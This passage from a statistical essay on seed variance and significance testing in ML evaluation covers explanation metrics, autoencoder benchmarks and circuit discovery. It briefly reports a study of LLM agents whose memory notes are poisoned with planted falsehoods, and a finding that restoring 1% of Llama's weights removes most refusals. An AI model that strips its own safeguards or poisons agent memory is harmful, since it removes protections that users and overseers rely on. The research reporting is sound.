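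Some researchers use the bootstrap only to describe the runs they have. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trains each litter detector with four seeds, lists all 256 resamples and treats an interval that excludes zero as a sign of "agreement across these runs, not population-level significance". This is a fair reading, because four differences all have the same sign one time in eight when there is no effect. The study also reports the four individual results, which are at least as informative as the interval.

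### The cost of turning scores into verdicts

A significance count turns each run into a pass or a fail. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured what this loses, though in a different setting. In XLand-MiniGrid, a small grid world, a program that sees only part of the map has to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained networks with and without memory on the same 30 seeds, then scored every finished network three more times to separate real differences between runs from luck in the test episodes.

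The network with memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the other in 58.9%. A run passed if its success rate reached 75% at two consecutive checks during training. From the variation between runs, Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many paired seeds would be needed for 80% power:

| True gap | Seeds needed, comparing success rates | Seeds needed, comparing the share of runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
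| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

The figure of three seeds is too low because the formula treats the seed SD as known. The table implies an SD of about 11.7 points for the paired gaps, so a true gap of 20 points corresponds to a d of 1.7. A paired t-test on three seeds would detect a gap of that size less than 40% of the time. Five seeds would give 80% power.

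Pass/fail verdicts need so many seeds because they ignore how far each run is from the threshold. A run that barely reaches 75% counts the same as one that reaches 99%, and a little luck can flip the verdict for a run near the threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca scored the same saved networks again, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. New test examples could likewise change the verdict on seed 2 in the invented data, which was barely significant. Luck in the test episodes accounted for an estimated 76% of the variance in verdicts, but only 25% of the variance in the success gap. Scoring each run three times would therefore reduce the seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in pass rate from 93 to 46, but those needed for a 5-point gap in success only from 43 to 36.

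The comparison between 11 and 93 seeds, however, exaggerates how many more runs pass/fail verdicts need than scores, because a 10-point gap in success and a 10-point gap in pass rate are different effects. The two networks differed by 25 points in success but by 87 points in pass rate (26 of 30 runs against none), so the verdicts separated them easily. If scores are normally distributed and one method raises them all slightly, detecting that same shift from verdicts takes about 1.6 times as many runs as detecting it from scores when the pass mark is at the median, and about 2.5 times as many when 87% of runs pass.

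### When three seeds hide the variation

Small samples can also hide how much seeds matter. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that save their own conclusions and reread them, so that false notes can multiply. A seed in this study determines the topic and the planted falsehood; it does not refer to a training run. They ran five models on each seed. Differences between seeds accounted for 2.0% of the variance in the final share of false notes when calculated from three seeds, 68.8% from nine and 67.6% from 53.

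The jump comes from a split among the nine seed topics. All five models ended up with mostly false notes on four topics and mostly true notes on the other five. If a researcher picks three of the nine at random, all three come from the same group 17% of the time, and the topic then appears to make almost no difference. A small sample can also miss occasional training failures. If 20% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 51% with three runs and 33% with five.

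Chen and colleagues then tested their three-seed findings on 44 new seeds. Of the first 15 runs, 8 had ended with mostly true notes and 7 with mostly false ones, but among the 220 new runs, mostly false notes were more than four times as common as mostly true ones. One rank correlation fell from 0.98 to between 0.31 and 0.80, depending on how they measured it, while another rose from 0.82 to 1.00. They could not have told from the original data which findings would hold up.

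Running more models on the same seeds didn't make up for having few seeds. With nine seeds and five models, the 45 runs carried about as much information about the overall average as 12 independent ones. Comparisons within a seed were less affected, since both sides shared the same topic.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured how unevenly its errors were distributed across groups of speakers. On audiobook recordings similar to the training data, the error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of more varied recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Stable accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee that other scores are stable.

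Ginjala and colleagues used the SDs across seeds to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs. One of their measures is the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served. For ethnic groups, its SD over six runs was 0.278, so detecting a difference of 0.5 between two systems with 80% power would take five seeds per system. For accents, the same calculation gives 94 seeds. They call these numbers accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the chi-square interval for the SD supports this. The six runs behind the five-seed estimate are compatible with a requirement of anywhere from 2 to 30 seeds. After training on about twice as much speech, the estimate fell from five seeds to one, so they advise against reusing a seed count from another setting.

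### How often five trials pick the same winner

Papers often use a few runs to rank several methods, so chance can also affect which method comes first. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) ran 1,000 trials for each of five methods for recognising images of a kind that a classifier never saw in training. It then drew five trials per method at random, picked the method with the highest average as the winner, and repeated this 10,000 times.

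Three methods each had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. On the hardest dataset, all five methods, including the simple baseline, won more than 15% of the time by one measure, though any single paper based on five trials would have reported only one winner. Kirchheim and colleagues also recorded how many trials were needed for Welch's test to show a significant difference between two methods. Only six pairings needed five or fewer, and some showed no significant difference even after 1,000.

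Each trial also hid a newly chosen set of image classes from the classifier, so the variation doesn't come from training seeds alone. The scores still varied considerably when the researchers fixed that set and changed only the seed, which also controlled the split into training and test images.

*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compares results from few and many seeds more directly, for methods that average many models trained on resampled data. Several differences that appeared in three seeds disappeared or reversed in the average over 100 seeds. The paper reports selected examples, so we can't use it to estimate reliably how often this happens.

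### Which numbers apply to explanation scores

Results expressed in seed SDs transfer most easily across metrics and fields. A paired t-test on five normally distributed differences has 40% power at a true d of 1, whether the scores are rewards, error rates or comprehensiveness. A bootstrap interval from three values is their range in any field. The shape of the distribution still matters. Colas and colleagues, for example, suspected that the distribution of their 42 rewards had two peaks.

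The number of seeds needed to detect a gap in raw units doesn't transfer to other tasks or metrics. The figure of 11 seeds for a 10-point gap depends on an SD of 11.7 points in one small grid world, and an explanation metric may vary much more or much less between seeds. Even two metrics calculated from the same trained models can need very different numbers of runs. In the speech study, one metric needed five seeds and another needed 94.

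In the invented experiment, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the missing SD. If the true seed SD of the differences were 0.0133, detecting a gain of 0.01 in comprehensiveness with 80% power would take 16 pairs of runs. It would take 8 pairs if the SD were 0.008, the lower end of its 95% interval, and about 116 if it were 0.038, the upper end.

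## Retraining experiments: how far explanations and their scores move between seeds

Measuring the seed SD of an explanation metric requires a retraining experiment, in which only the training seed changes. Even then, two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to training.

### Training noise, explainer noise and evaluation noise

Training noise is the variation between models trained with different seeds. Explainer noise is the variation between repeated explanations of the same trained model. LIME, for example, deletes random sets of words and measures how the prediction changes, so it can highlight different words each time it runs. Evaluation noise is the variation between scores when the model and its explanations stay the same. It comes from the choice of test examples or from random steps in the metric, such as training a small classifier.

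Suppose a researcher trains R models, runs the explainer K times on each and evaluates every result M times. If all the random choices are independent,

variance of the average score = V(training) / R + V(explainer) / (R × K) + V(evaluation) / (R × K × M)

Adding seeds reduces all three terms, except for any error the runs share because they use the same test set. Adding explainer runs or evaluations does not change the first term.

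In the invented data, the five differences have an SD of 0.0133, and each has a standard error of 0.006 from its 1,000 test examples. Even if those sampling errors were fully independent between runs, removing them would only lower the SD to √(0.0133² − 0.006²) = 0.0119. Unlimited test examples would therefore lower the standard error of the mean from 0.0059 to 0.0053 at best, while two more seeds would lower it to about 0.0050.

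### One hundred equally accurate classifiers

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 classifiers to sort French press articles into information and opinion. Each started from CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and only the seed changed. They kept the 100 most accurate models after checking that the best and worst of these did not differ significantly in accuracy. With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy of 90% (assumed here for illustration), a gap of up to about 1.9 percentage points would not be significant, so the models are close in accuracy but not identical.

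They then explained predictions only for texts that all 100 models put in the same class. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output back through the network and gives each word a relevance score. It always produces the same explanation for the same model and text, so any difference between the models' explanations of a text is training noise.

In one text of 51 words, most words were among the seven most relevant for at least one model when training had adjusted all the weights. When training had adjusted only the final classification layers, just ten different words appeared in the top seven across all 100 models. A seed SD measured on partly frozen models would therefore be a poor estimate of the seed SD for fully trained ones.

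### Two ways to measure agreement between explanations

For a single text, the relevance scores form a grid with one row per model and one column per word. Bogaert and colleagues start from three quantities that earlier work had proposed:

signal = variance over words of the mean relevance over seeds

noise = mean over words of the variance of relevance over seeds

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

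The ratio is high when the average explanation separates the words clearly and each word's relevance moves little between seeds. It can miss obvious disagreement, though, as two invented pairs of models show:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, model 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| First pair, model 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second pair, model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
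| Second pair, model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Every word has the same two scores in both pairs of models, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. But the models in the first pair rank the words identically, while those in the second have a correlation of −0.6.

For comparing many texts or settings, Bogaert and colleagues prefer the correlation between each explanation and the mean explanation. In the example, this correlation is 1 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. It has the opposite weakness, because it ignores that one model in the first pair gives every word 0.4 more relevance than the other. Bogaert and colleagues suggest box plots of the individual words to show such differences.

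If two models correlate at −0.6, a correlation of 0.45 between each model and their mean overstates their agreement. It is positive only because each model supplies half of that mean. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this by averaging 90 models, correlating the other ten with that average, and repeating until every model has been left out of the average once.

Their confidence interval starts by converting each correlation ρ to a scale on which the values are closer to normally distributed:

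F = arctanh(ρ) = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

With m models, a mean of F̄ and an SD of s on this scale, the limits are

tanh(F̄ − 2s/√m) and tanh(F̄ + 2s/√m)

If F̄ were 0.5 and s were 0.3, the interval would be 0.41 to 0.51 with 100 models. With five models, the multiplier should be 2.78, from the t-distribution, instead of 2. The interval would then be 0.13 to 0.70, which covers anything from almost no agreement to fairly strong agreement. Longer texts make each correlation more precise but don't necessarily narrow the interval, because the models may still differ just as much from one another. The interval is approximate, since each explanation contributes to the averages for the others.

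The correlation itself also depends on the number of models. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of r, the correlation between one explanation and the average of k others is

r / √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

For r = 0.2, this metric is 0.26 with three runs, 0.32 with five and 0.44 with 100, even though the explanations agree equally well in each case. A reader who used it to compare a five-seed study with a 100-seed study would wrongly conclude that the five-seed study's explanations are less stable.

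### Agreement between models and between people

*Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) used the same metric on ten short texts, with 100 fine-tuned models and 42 human annotators who highlighted the words behind their own decisions. As the researchers included more words from each model's explanation, the correlation with the mean levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. By the formula above, 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between two models, and 0.4 to about 0.17.

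Agreement was lower on the single most important word than on all the words, and it dropped much more for the models than for the annotators. This matters because many users would see only a short highlight. Difficult texts can't fully explain the disagreement, since agreement was higher on opinion texts for the annotators but higher on news for the models.

The format of an explanation also affects how sensitive a metric is to training noise. When Bogaert and colleagues rounded the relevance scores to four levels without changing the models, agreement on the top word rose and agreement on all words fell.

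For one opinion text, even the prediction depended on the seed, with 43 models classifying it as opinion and 57 as news. The study analysed only the explanations from the 43 correct models. That is reasonable for comparing explanations of the same prediction, but it leaves out some of the largest effects of the seed. A researcher with only three runs would have a 26% chance of seeing them all agree on this text, and might then never notice that the prediction varies between seeds.

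A finite set of test examples could also make two models' explanations look different when they are not. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, checked this with two BERT-type models, ten fine-tuning seeds and six explanation methods. The training data were random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. For each seed, they recorded the position of the most important token in each of 1,000 test sequences, then measured how much the distribution of positions differed between seeds. They compared these differences with those between ten simulated models, for which the positions were drawn at random. The real differences were larger than the simulated ones for every combination of model, method and dataset (p < 0.05).

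Retraining can therefore change a model's systematic preferences, such as a tendency for the first token to come out as important, and averaging over more examples won't remove that change. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to useful classifiers, because data with random labels contain no pattern that would lead different seeds to the same explanation.

### Five model seeds against five explainer seeds

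Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), separates training noise from explainer noise. Its models use students' clicks to predict whether they will pass an online course. The main explanation method searches for the smallest change in a student's behaviour that would alter the prediction, and gives each feature an importance between 0 and 1.

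For each of four courses, Swamy trained five models with different seeds and explained their predictions for the same 100 students. Swamy then kept the best of the five models fixed and ran the explanation method on it with five different seeds. The importance scores varied far more between models than between runs of the explanation method. On two courses, the explanation method's seed made almost no difference.

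The models were almost equally accurate. In one signal processing course, their balanced accuracy was 0.98 with a spread of 0.01, yet time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one model and 0.00 in another. A student could therefore get different advice depending on which model the university used.

With LIME and SHAP, both the training seed and the explainer's seed mattered. If a study runs a noisy explainer once per model, the variation between models can include explainer noise. Suppose the SD is 0.10 between models and 0.06 between repeated explanations of one model. If the two sources are independent, the SD due to training alone is √(0.10² − 0.06²) = 0.08. Averaging several explanations of each model would bring the measured SD close to 0.08 without retraining.

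Swamy also tried to reduce training noise by adding slightly altered, deliberately misleading examples to the training data. With the original explanation method, importance scores then varied less between seeds on some courses. Part of this improvement may be an artefact of explanations using fewer features. On the signal-processing course, the share of features with an importance above 0.01 fell from 18% to 5%. A feature that scores zero in every run has an SD of zero, so explanations with fewer features look more consistent even if the remaining features' scores still change. The benefit did not reliably extend to LIME and SHAP, and variation increased on a small linear algebra course.

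Interviews in the same thesis suggest that users would not expect this much training noise. Three of the 15 education researchers interviewed could not imagine two models with the same architecture agreeing that a student was struggling but giving different reasons. The participants trusted the models less as the disagreement grew, but their trust in two human teaching assistants who disagreed in the same way did not change.

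These experiments measure how much explanations change between seeds, not how much their scores change. If one model relies on "gorgeous" and another on "seductive", their explanations differ, but both can be faithful and have the same comprehensiveness. Estimating the score's standard deviation across seeds therefore requires computing the score for each retrained model.

### Five evaluations of one autoencoder

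*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of quality metrics for sparse autoencoders. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the benchmark relies on indirect tests. Its probing metrics train a small classifier on one or a few features, for example to recognise the language of a text. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. Three other metrics, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, test whether altering or deleting features affects only the intended concept.

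Chanin isolated evaluation noise by running every metric five times, with different random seeds, on one publicly available autoencoder. Because the autoencoder never changed, any variation in a metric's scores came from the evaluation itself.

| Metric | Mean | SD over five evaluations | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
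| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing on five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher evaluates two autoencoders once each. If σ is the true SD of a single evaluation, the difference between two independent scores has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², and so an SD of σ√2. With σ known, the two-sided 5% threshold would be 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ. But σ has to come from five evaluations, which leaves four degrees of freedom, so 2.776 from the t-distribution replaces 1.96:

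smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × SD = 3.93 × SD

If the researcher evaluates each autoencoder S times, Chanin's formula for the threshold becomes t × SD × √(2/S), with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom for t. The threshold is then 2.27 SDs for three evaluations each and 1.46 SDs for five. Chanin prints 1.6 and 1.0, which are too low. For the SCR score in the table, three evaluations each would lower the threshold to 0.050, not to the 0.035 that 1.6 SDs would give.

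The thresholds also need recalculating for other autoencoders. Chanin estimates that the SD varies up to about twofold among the four autoencoders in the audit, but the reported SDs for that same SCR score range from 0.007 on one built for Llama to 0.060 on one built for GPT-2. This roughly ninefold difference is hard to explain by the error in estimating each SD from five runs.

A difference above 3.93 SDs is evidence that one trained autoencoder scores higher than another, but like a per-run test, it can't show that the training method caused the higher score.

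### Twelve training runs and 34 metrics

For the question about training methods, Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three seeds each. The variants differed in a single setting. Each of the 12 runs supplied scores from nine checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, so every metric had 108 scores. Chanin split their variance into three parts:

- the variance between the four variants' means
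- the variance between seeds of the same variant, averaged over variants
- the variance between checkpoints of the same run, averaged over runs

Chanin reports each part as a share of the total. To see what share chance could produce, he simulated 108 independent random scores 5,000 times. The variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one simulation in 1,000, so he treats any share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the variants differ. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Four measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity or how many of its features are ever active, two are probing scores on 113 datasets, and one is RAVEL's "disentangle" score.

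This threshold treats the 108 scores as independent even though they come from only 12 runs, an error known as pseudoreplication. If the variants were identical and all the noise came from seeds, the variant's share would exceed 0.20 about 55% of the time.

A safer test averages the nine checkpoints of each run and compares the 12 resulting numbers. The published shares are enough to calculate it:

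F = 3 × variant share / seed share, with 3 and 8 degrees of freedom

| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint | p from 12 run averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | < 0.001 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| SCR, ten features deleted | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Probing on five datasets, one feature | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
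| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | < 0.01 |

RAVEL's score no longer counts as clear evidence, because it varies as much between seeds as between variants. TPP with 500 deletions is stronger evidence than its tiny variant share suggests, because the three seeds rank the variants in nearly the same order. The share is tiny only because the score changes so much during training. The main result still holds, since most of the 34 metrics still can't separate these variants with three seeds.

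For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant came first on each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported one of three winners, depending on the seed. Choosing winners at random from the four variants would produce this pattern more often, with probability (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = 0.375, or for about 13 metrics. Chanin therefore offers the nine as an illustration and not as separate evidence. Agreement between seeds is more informative, because the audit found the same winner on all three seeds for nine metrics, compared with about two expected by chance, although related metrics are not independent.

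Chanin calls three seeds the minimum for splitting the variance this way and warns against reading much into the individual shares. Three runs of one variant give only two degrees of freedom for estimating the seed SD. Pooling four variants with three runs each gives eight, if all four have the same true SD. This narrows the 95% interval for the SD from 0.52 to 6.28 times the estimate to 0.68 to 1.92 times.

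Reconstruction error also shows that a score can stay about the same between seeds while the explanation changes. Its seed share rounds to zero, but Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different seeds can have only a minority of their features in common. Different sets of features can evidently reconstruct a model's activity about equally well.

### Errors that no number of seeds removes

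A metric can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this with artificial data built from 16,384 known features, which allowed each benchmark score to be compared with the autoencoder's true quality. Across 35 autoencoders, probing scores mostly rose with true quality, but SCR scores with 500 deletions fell, with a rank correlation of −0.64 on one measure of true quality. Even with ten deletions, its standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

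SCR and TPP with 500 deletions also declined as training went on, so an almost untrained autoencoder scored higher than a finished one. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. Training more seeds would only make their misleading averages more precise. Metrics that cover more datasets are a better remedy. The probing score based on 113 datasets was the most reliable in the audit, and the five-dataset version was much noisier.

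Training time is less of an obstacle to adding seeds here than it usually is. Each of the 12 training runs took about three hours on one high-end graphics processor, for a total of about 36 hours, while scoring all the checkpoints in the audit took an estimated 500 to 650 hours. A researcher who scored fewer checkpoints could train with more seeds in the same total time.

### Circuits that change while the model stays fixed

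A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Researchers usually find circuits by estimating each connection's average effect on the output over many inputs and keeping the connections with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how stable the resulting circuits are for three existing language models. They did not retrain the models, so all the variation they found comes from explainer noise or their settings.

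Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share 72% of their connections. They tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

They trace the instability to connections whose effects differ greatly between inputs. With a fast approximation, the SD of a connection's effect across single inputs was often larger than its mean. Averaging reduces the resulting error. If the SD equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs brings the standard error down to 10% of the mean. The cut-off for including a connection is probably the larger problem, because a small change in the average can move a borderline connection in or out of the circuit.

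Overlap was higher than 0.561 with newly generated inputs (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). This is odd because new inputs add sampling noise. Larger generated datasets would explain it, so the 0.561 may partly reflect how much data each search used.

Changing the settings had larger effects. For one task on a Llama model, two versions of the search produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. Training with more seeds can't average this effect away, because every run would use the same settings.

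Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the causes of this variance. Their approximation follows each connection's activity step by step as it changes between two inputs, whereas the earlier method assumed a constant rate of change. They tested it on four samples of 1,000 inputs each. The new method gave higher or similar overlap between the circuits, so some of the earlier instability came from the estimation method rather than the model.

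When Wu and colleagues compared sentence templates for the verb-agreement task in a small GPT-2 model, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. They conclude that the model uses different parts for different phrasings. If they are right, averaging over templates would hide a real difference in how the model works. The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases doesn't directly contradict this, because they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

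Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit that works well on average can score terribly on individual inputs. The usual score, here called unfaithfulness, is

unfaithfulness = | 1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect) |

A perfect circuit scores 0, but the circuit scored about 20 on one input. Such extreme scores mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, because dividing by that effect turned even a small error into a very large score. The absolute gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on those inputs.

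Rescaled explanation metrics can have the same problem. In the film-review example from *ICE*, the divisor is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on an empty input, or 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28. A change of 0.05 in confidence therefore moves the rescaled score by 0.18. If another training seed gave a confidence of 0.51 on the full text, the divisor would be 0.01, and the same change would move the score by 5. One such example among 1,000 would shift that run's average by 0.005, almost a third of the invented difference between methods A and B.

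## Published explanation evaluations, read again

Some explanation tests require retraining even when the study isn't about seeds. The best known is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. When a researcher deletes the important pixels from an image, the model's confidence may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues therefore removed the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, trained a new model on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. Madsen and colleagues later made the test recursive for text. They removed some words, retrained, computed a new explanation from the retrained model, and repeated the cycle, because other words can carry the same information as the removed ones.

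Using several seeds in such a test doesn't necessarily support conclusions about other trained models. If a researcher explains one original model and then trains five new ones on the reduced data, the spread of the five accuracies is only evaluation noise. To make a claim about explanations of other models trained the same way, the researcher would also need to train the original model several times.

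Testing five explanation methods at five amounts of removal takes 25 retrainings for each original model, or 125 if each uses five seeds. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster version that keeps the highest-scoring features and fine-tunes only the model's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is 100 times faster than full retraining. Leaving aside the time needed to compute the explanations, the original model and its 25 evaluations would then take as long as 1.25 training runs instead of 26, so a researcher could evaluate explanations for about 20 original models in the time full retraining takes for one.

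Cai and colleagues also found a flaw in ROAR that extra seeds can't fix. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive scores and leaves those with large negative scores, which often carry information about the correct answer too. The retrained model learns from them and stays accurate, so a good explanation looks bad. This casts doubt on ROAR's surprising result that many popular explanation methods do no better than random choice. In one image experiment that removed 90% of the features, ranking features by the absolute value of their scores brought accuracy 6% below random removal, as a good explanation should.

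### Significance without retraining

In *ICE*, where the models stay fixed, Basu and Chakraborty use 50 random sets of words for each text. The win rate is the share of these sets that the highlighted words beat, and

d = (score of highlighted words − mean score of random sets) / SD of the random sets' scores

If the random scores followed a normal distribution and d were the same for every sentence, d would determine the win rate. The published values don't fit that relationship well:

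| Model, data and method | d | Win rate that d implies | Reported win rate | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI, gradient | 2.50 | 99.4% | 97.2% | extraordinarily large |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 3.77 | 99.99% | 86.4% | very large |
| Qwen 2.5, film reviews, attention | 1.96 | 97.5% | 94.9% | very large |
| GPT-2, French reviews, gradient | −2.36 | 0.9% | about 16% | worse than random |

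The highlighted words beat random ones about 16% of the time, although the reported d of −2.36 suggests they almost never do. This is probably because d varies between sentences and a few extreme values pull the average down. The labels don't follow d either, since a d of 3.77 gets a weaker label than a d of 2.50. The win rate is easier to interpret, and Basu and Chakraborty sensibly treat it as their main result.

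The paper's BERT tests also include a "significance rate", which appears to be the share of test examples with a significant result. The rates of 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4% correspond to exactly 57, 166 and 287 of 500 examples. The other 17 rates are all 0%, possibly because of the correction for multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure counts the k smallest of 500 p-values as significant if the k-th is at most 0.10 × k / 500. The BERT tests use 100 random sets, so no p-value can be below 1/101 (about 0.0099), and k must be at least 50. If the paper applied the correction across all 500 examples, the rate could only be 0% or at least 10%. An explanation method that beat every random set on 9% of the examples would then be reported as 0%. With 1,000 random sets, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 1%.

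Like d, the significance rate doesn't include variation between training seeds. The intervals for the win rates leave out both this variation and the variation from the choice of prompt. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate for attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% over five wordings of the prompt, with an SD of 12.6 points. The interval for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, 82.1% to 90.7%, is also wider than 500 examples can produce. Its margin is about 4.3 points either side, but with an average win rate of 86.4%, 500 examples give a margin of at most about 3.0 points. About 245 usable examples would explain the wider interval.

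The study does support conclusions about the models it tested. For instance, it shows that gradient explanations of some of these models are worse than random words. A researcher who looked only at raw scores would miss this. These conclusions are enough for someone who wants to explain one of the released models with one of the study's prompts.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also explain existing language models, but their explanation method requires training. It learns a score for every component of a network, such as an attention head. At each step it draws a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a different input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. All the scores start at zero, so a new seed would mainly change the sequence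 of k values and inputs, and the resulting variation would be explainer noise.

Arora and colleagues test significance across the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and language model. They compare their method with each rival using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 12 differences by size and takes their signs into account. All the comparisons have p below 0.05 after correction. Twelve pairs are enough to reach that threshold, because the test's lowest possible p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, which rises only to about 0.004 when multiplied by the number of rivals, eight. The 12 combinations aren't fully independent, though, since six of them use the same Llama model.

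The test is evidence that the method would also do well on similar tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with another seed. Still, a reversal is unlikely because the lead is large. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the method averages 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it leads by at least 45.9% in every combination.

The same paper searches for the weights that make Llama refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the 8B model's weights to their values before instruction training removes most refusals, while accuracy on maths problems is 79.5 ± 2.9%, compared with 81.0 ± 2.8% for the unchanged model. Both margins match the standard error of a percentage from 200 questions:

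√(0.795 × 0.205 / 200) = 0.029

They therefore reflect the choice of questions. This version of the method uses reinforcement learning, so a second and third training run would be especially useful.

### Three runs and a bootstrap interval

In Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, the models do vary. The study tests whether classifiers improve when an extra term in training pushes their attention towards words that people marked as important. It covers four models and 14 versions of six tasks, with three seeds for each. The result is a ratio:

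improvement ratio = F1 with human rationales / F1 without them

F1 is a measure of classification accuracy, so this ratio measures how well the model performs, not how good its explanations are.

Kamp and colleagues resample the three runs with replacement 1,000 times and call an improvement consistent if the lower end of the resulting 95% interval is above 1. By this test, the improvement was consistent on 83% of the task versions where BERT improved on average (5 of 6). The corresponding figures were 43% for Pythia (3 of 7), 25% for ModernBERT (2 of 8) and 0% for GPT-Neo (0 of 6).

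Bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. Even if the rationales had no effect, about 18% of the study's intervals would exclude 1 if it resampled the two groups of models separately, and 25% would if it resampled matched pairs. Across 56 combinations of model and task, chance would produce 10 to 14 such intervals. The paper's full list has 17, with 11 above 1 and six below. The paper's percentages leave out the six apparent losses because they count only cases where the average improved.

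The individual scores aren't in the paper, but its intervals make an approximate correction possible. If the groups were resampled separately, a t-interval would be about 1.7 times as wide:

| Model and task | Average ratio | Bootstrap interval | Approximate t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, hate speech (all marked words) | 1.22 | 1.185 to 1.252 | 1.16 to 1.28 |
| BERT, recognising arguments on new topics | 1.14 | 1.104 to 1.176 | 1.08 to 1.20 |
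| BERT, recognising subordinate clauses | 1.01 | 1.004 to 1.011 | 1.001 to 1.014 |
| Pythia, hate speech (all marked words) | 1.07 | 1.003 to 1.144 | 0.95 to 1.20 |

Only the first three of the 11 apparent gains still have intervals that exclude 1. The intervals for the two largest would exclude 1 even if the study had resampled matched pairs, which would require a wider correction. Of the three, only those two are big enough to matter much. BERT's F1 on new topics rose from 0.692 to about 0.79. ModernBERT's gain on hate speech is harder to interpret, because its F1 without rationales was only 0.499, compared with 0.660 for BERT. The rationales may have compensated for poor training settings, since the researchers mostly kept the defaults.

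Kamp and colleagues warn that their intervals need caution with only three runs, and they print all 56, so readers can make this correction. They are similarly careful about sufficiency, their explanation metric. They expected training with rationales to help most when the rationales alone were nearly enough for the prediction. For BERT, the correlation had the expected sign (−0.49), but p was 0.33. The sample size for this correlation is six, the number of tasks, however many runs were averaged for each task. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be negative, zero or positive.

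### The same count from different seeds

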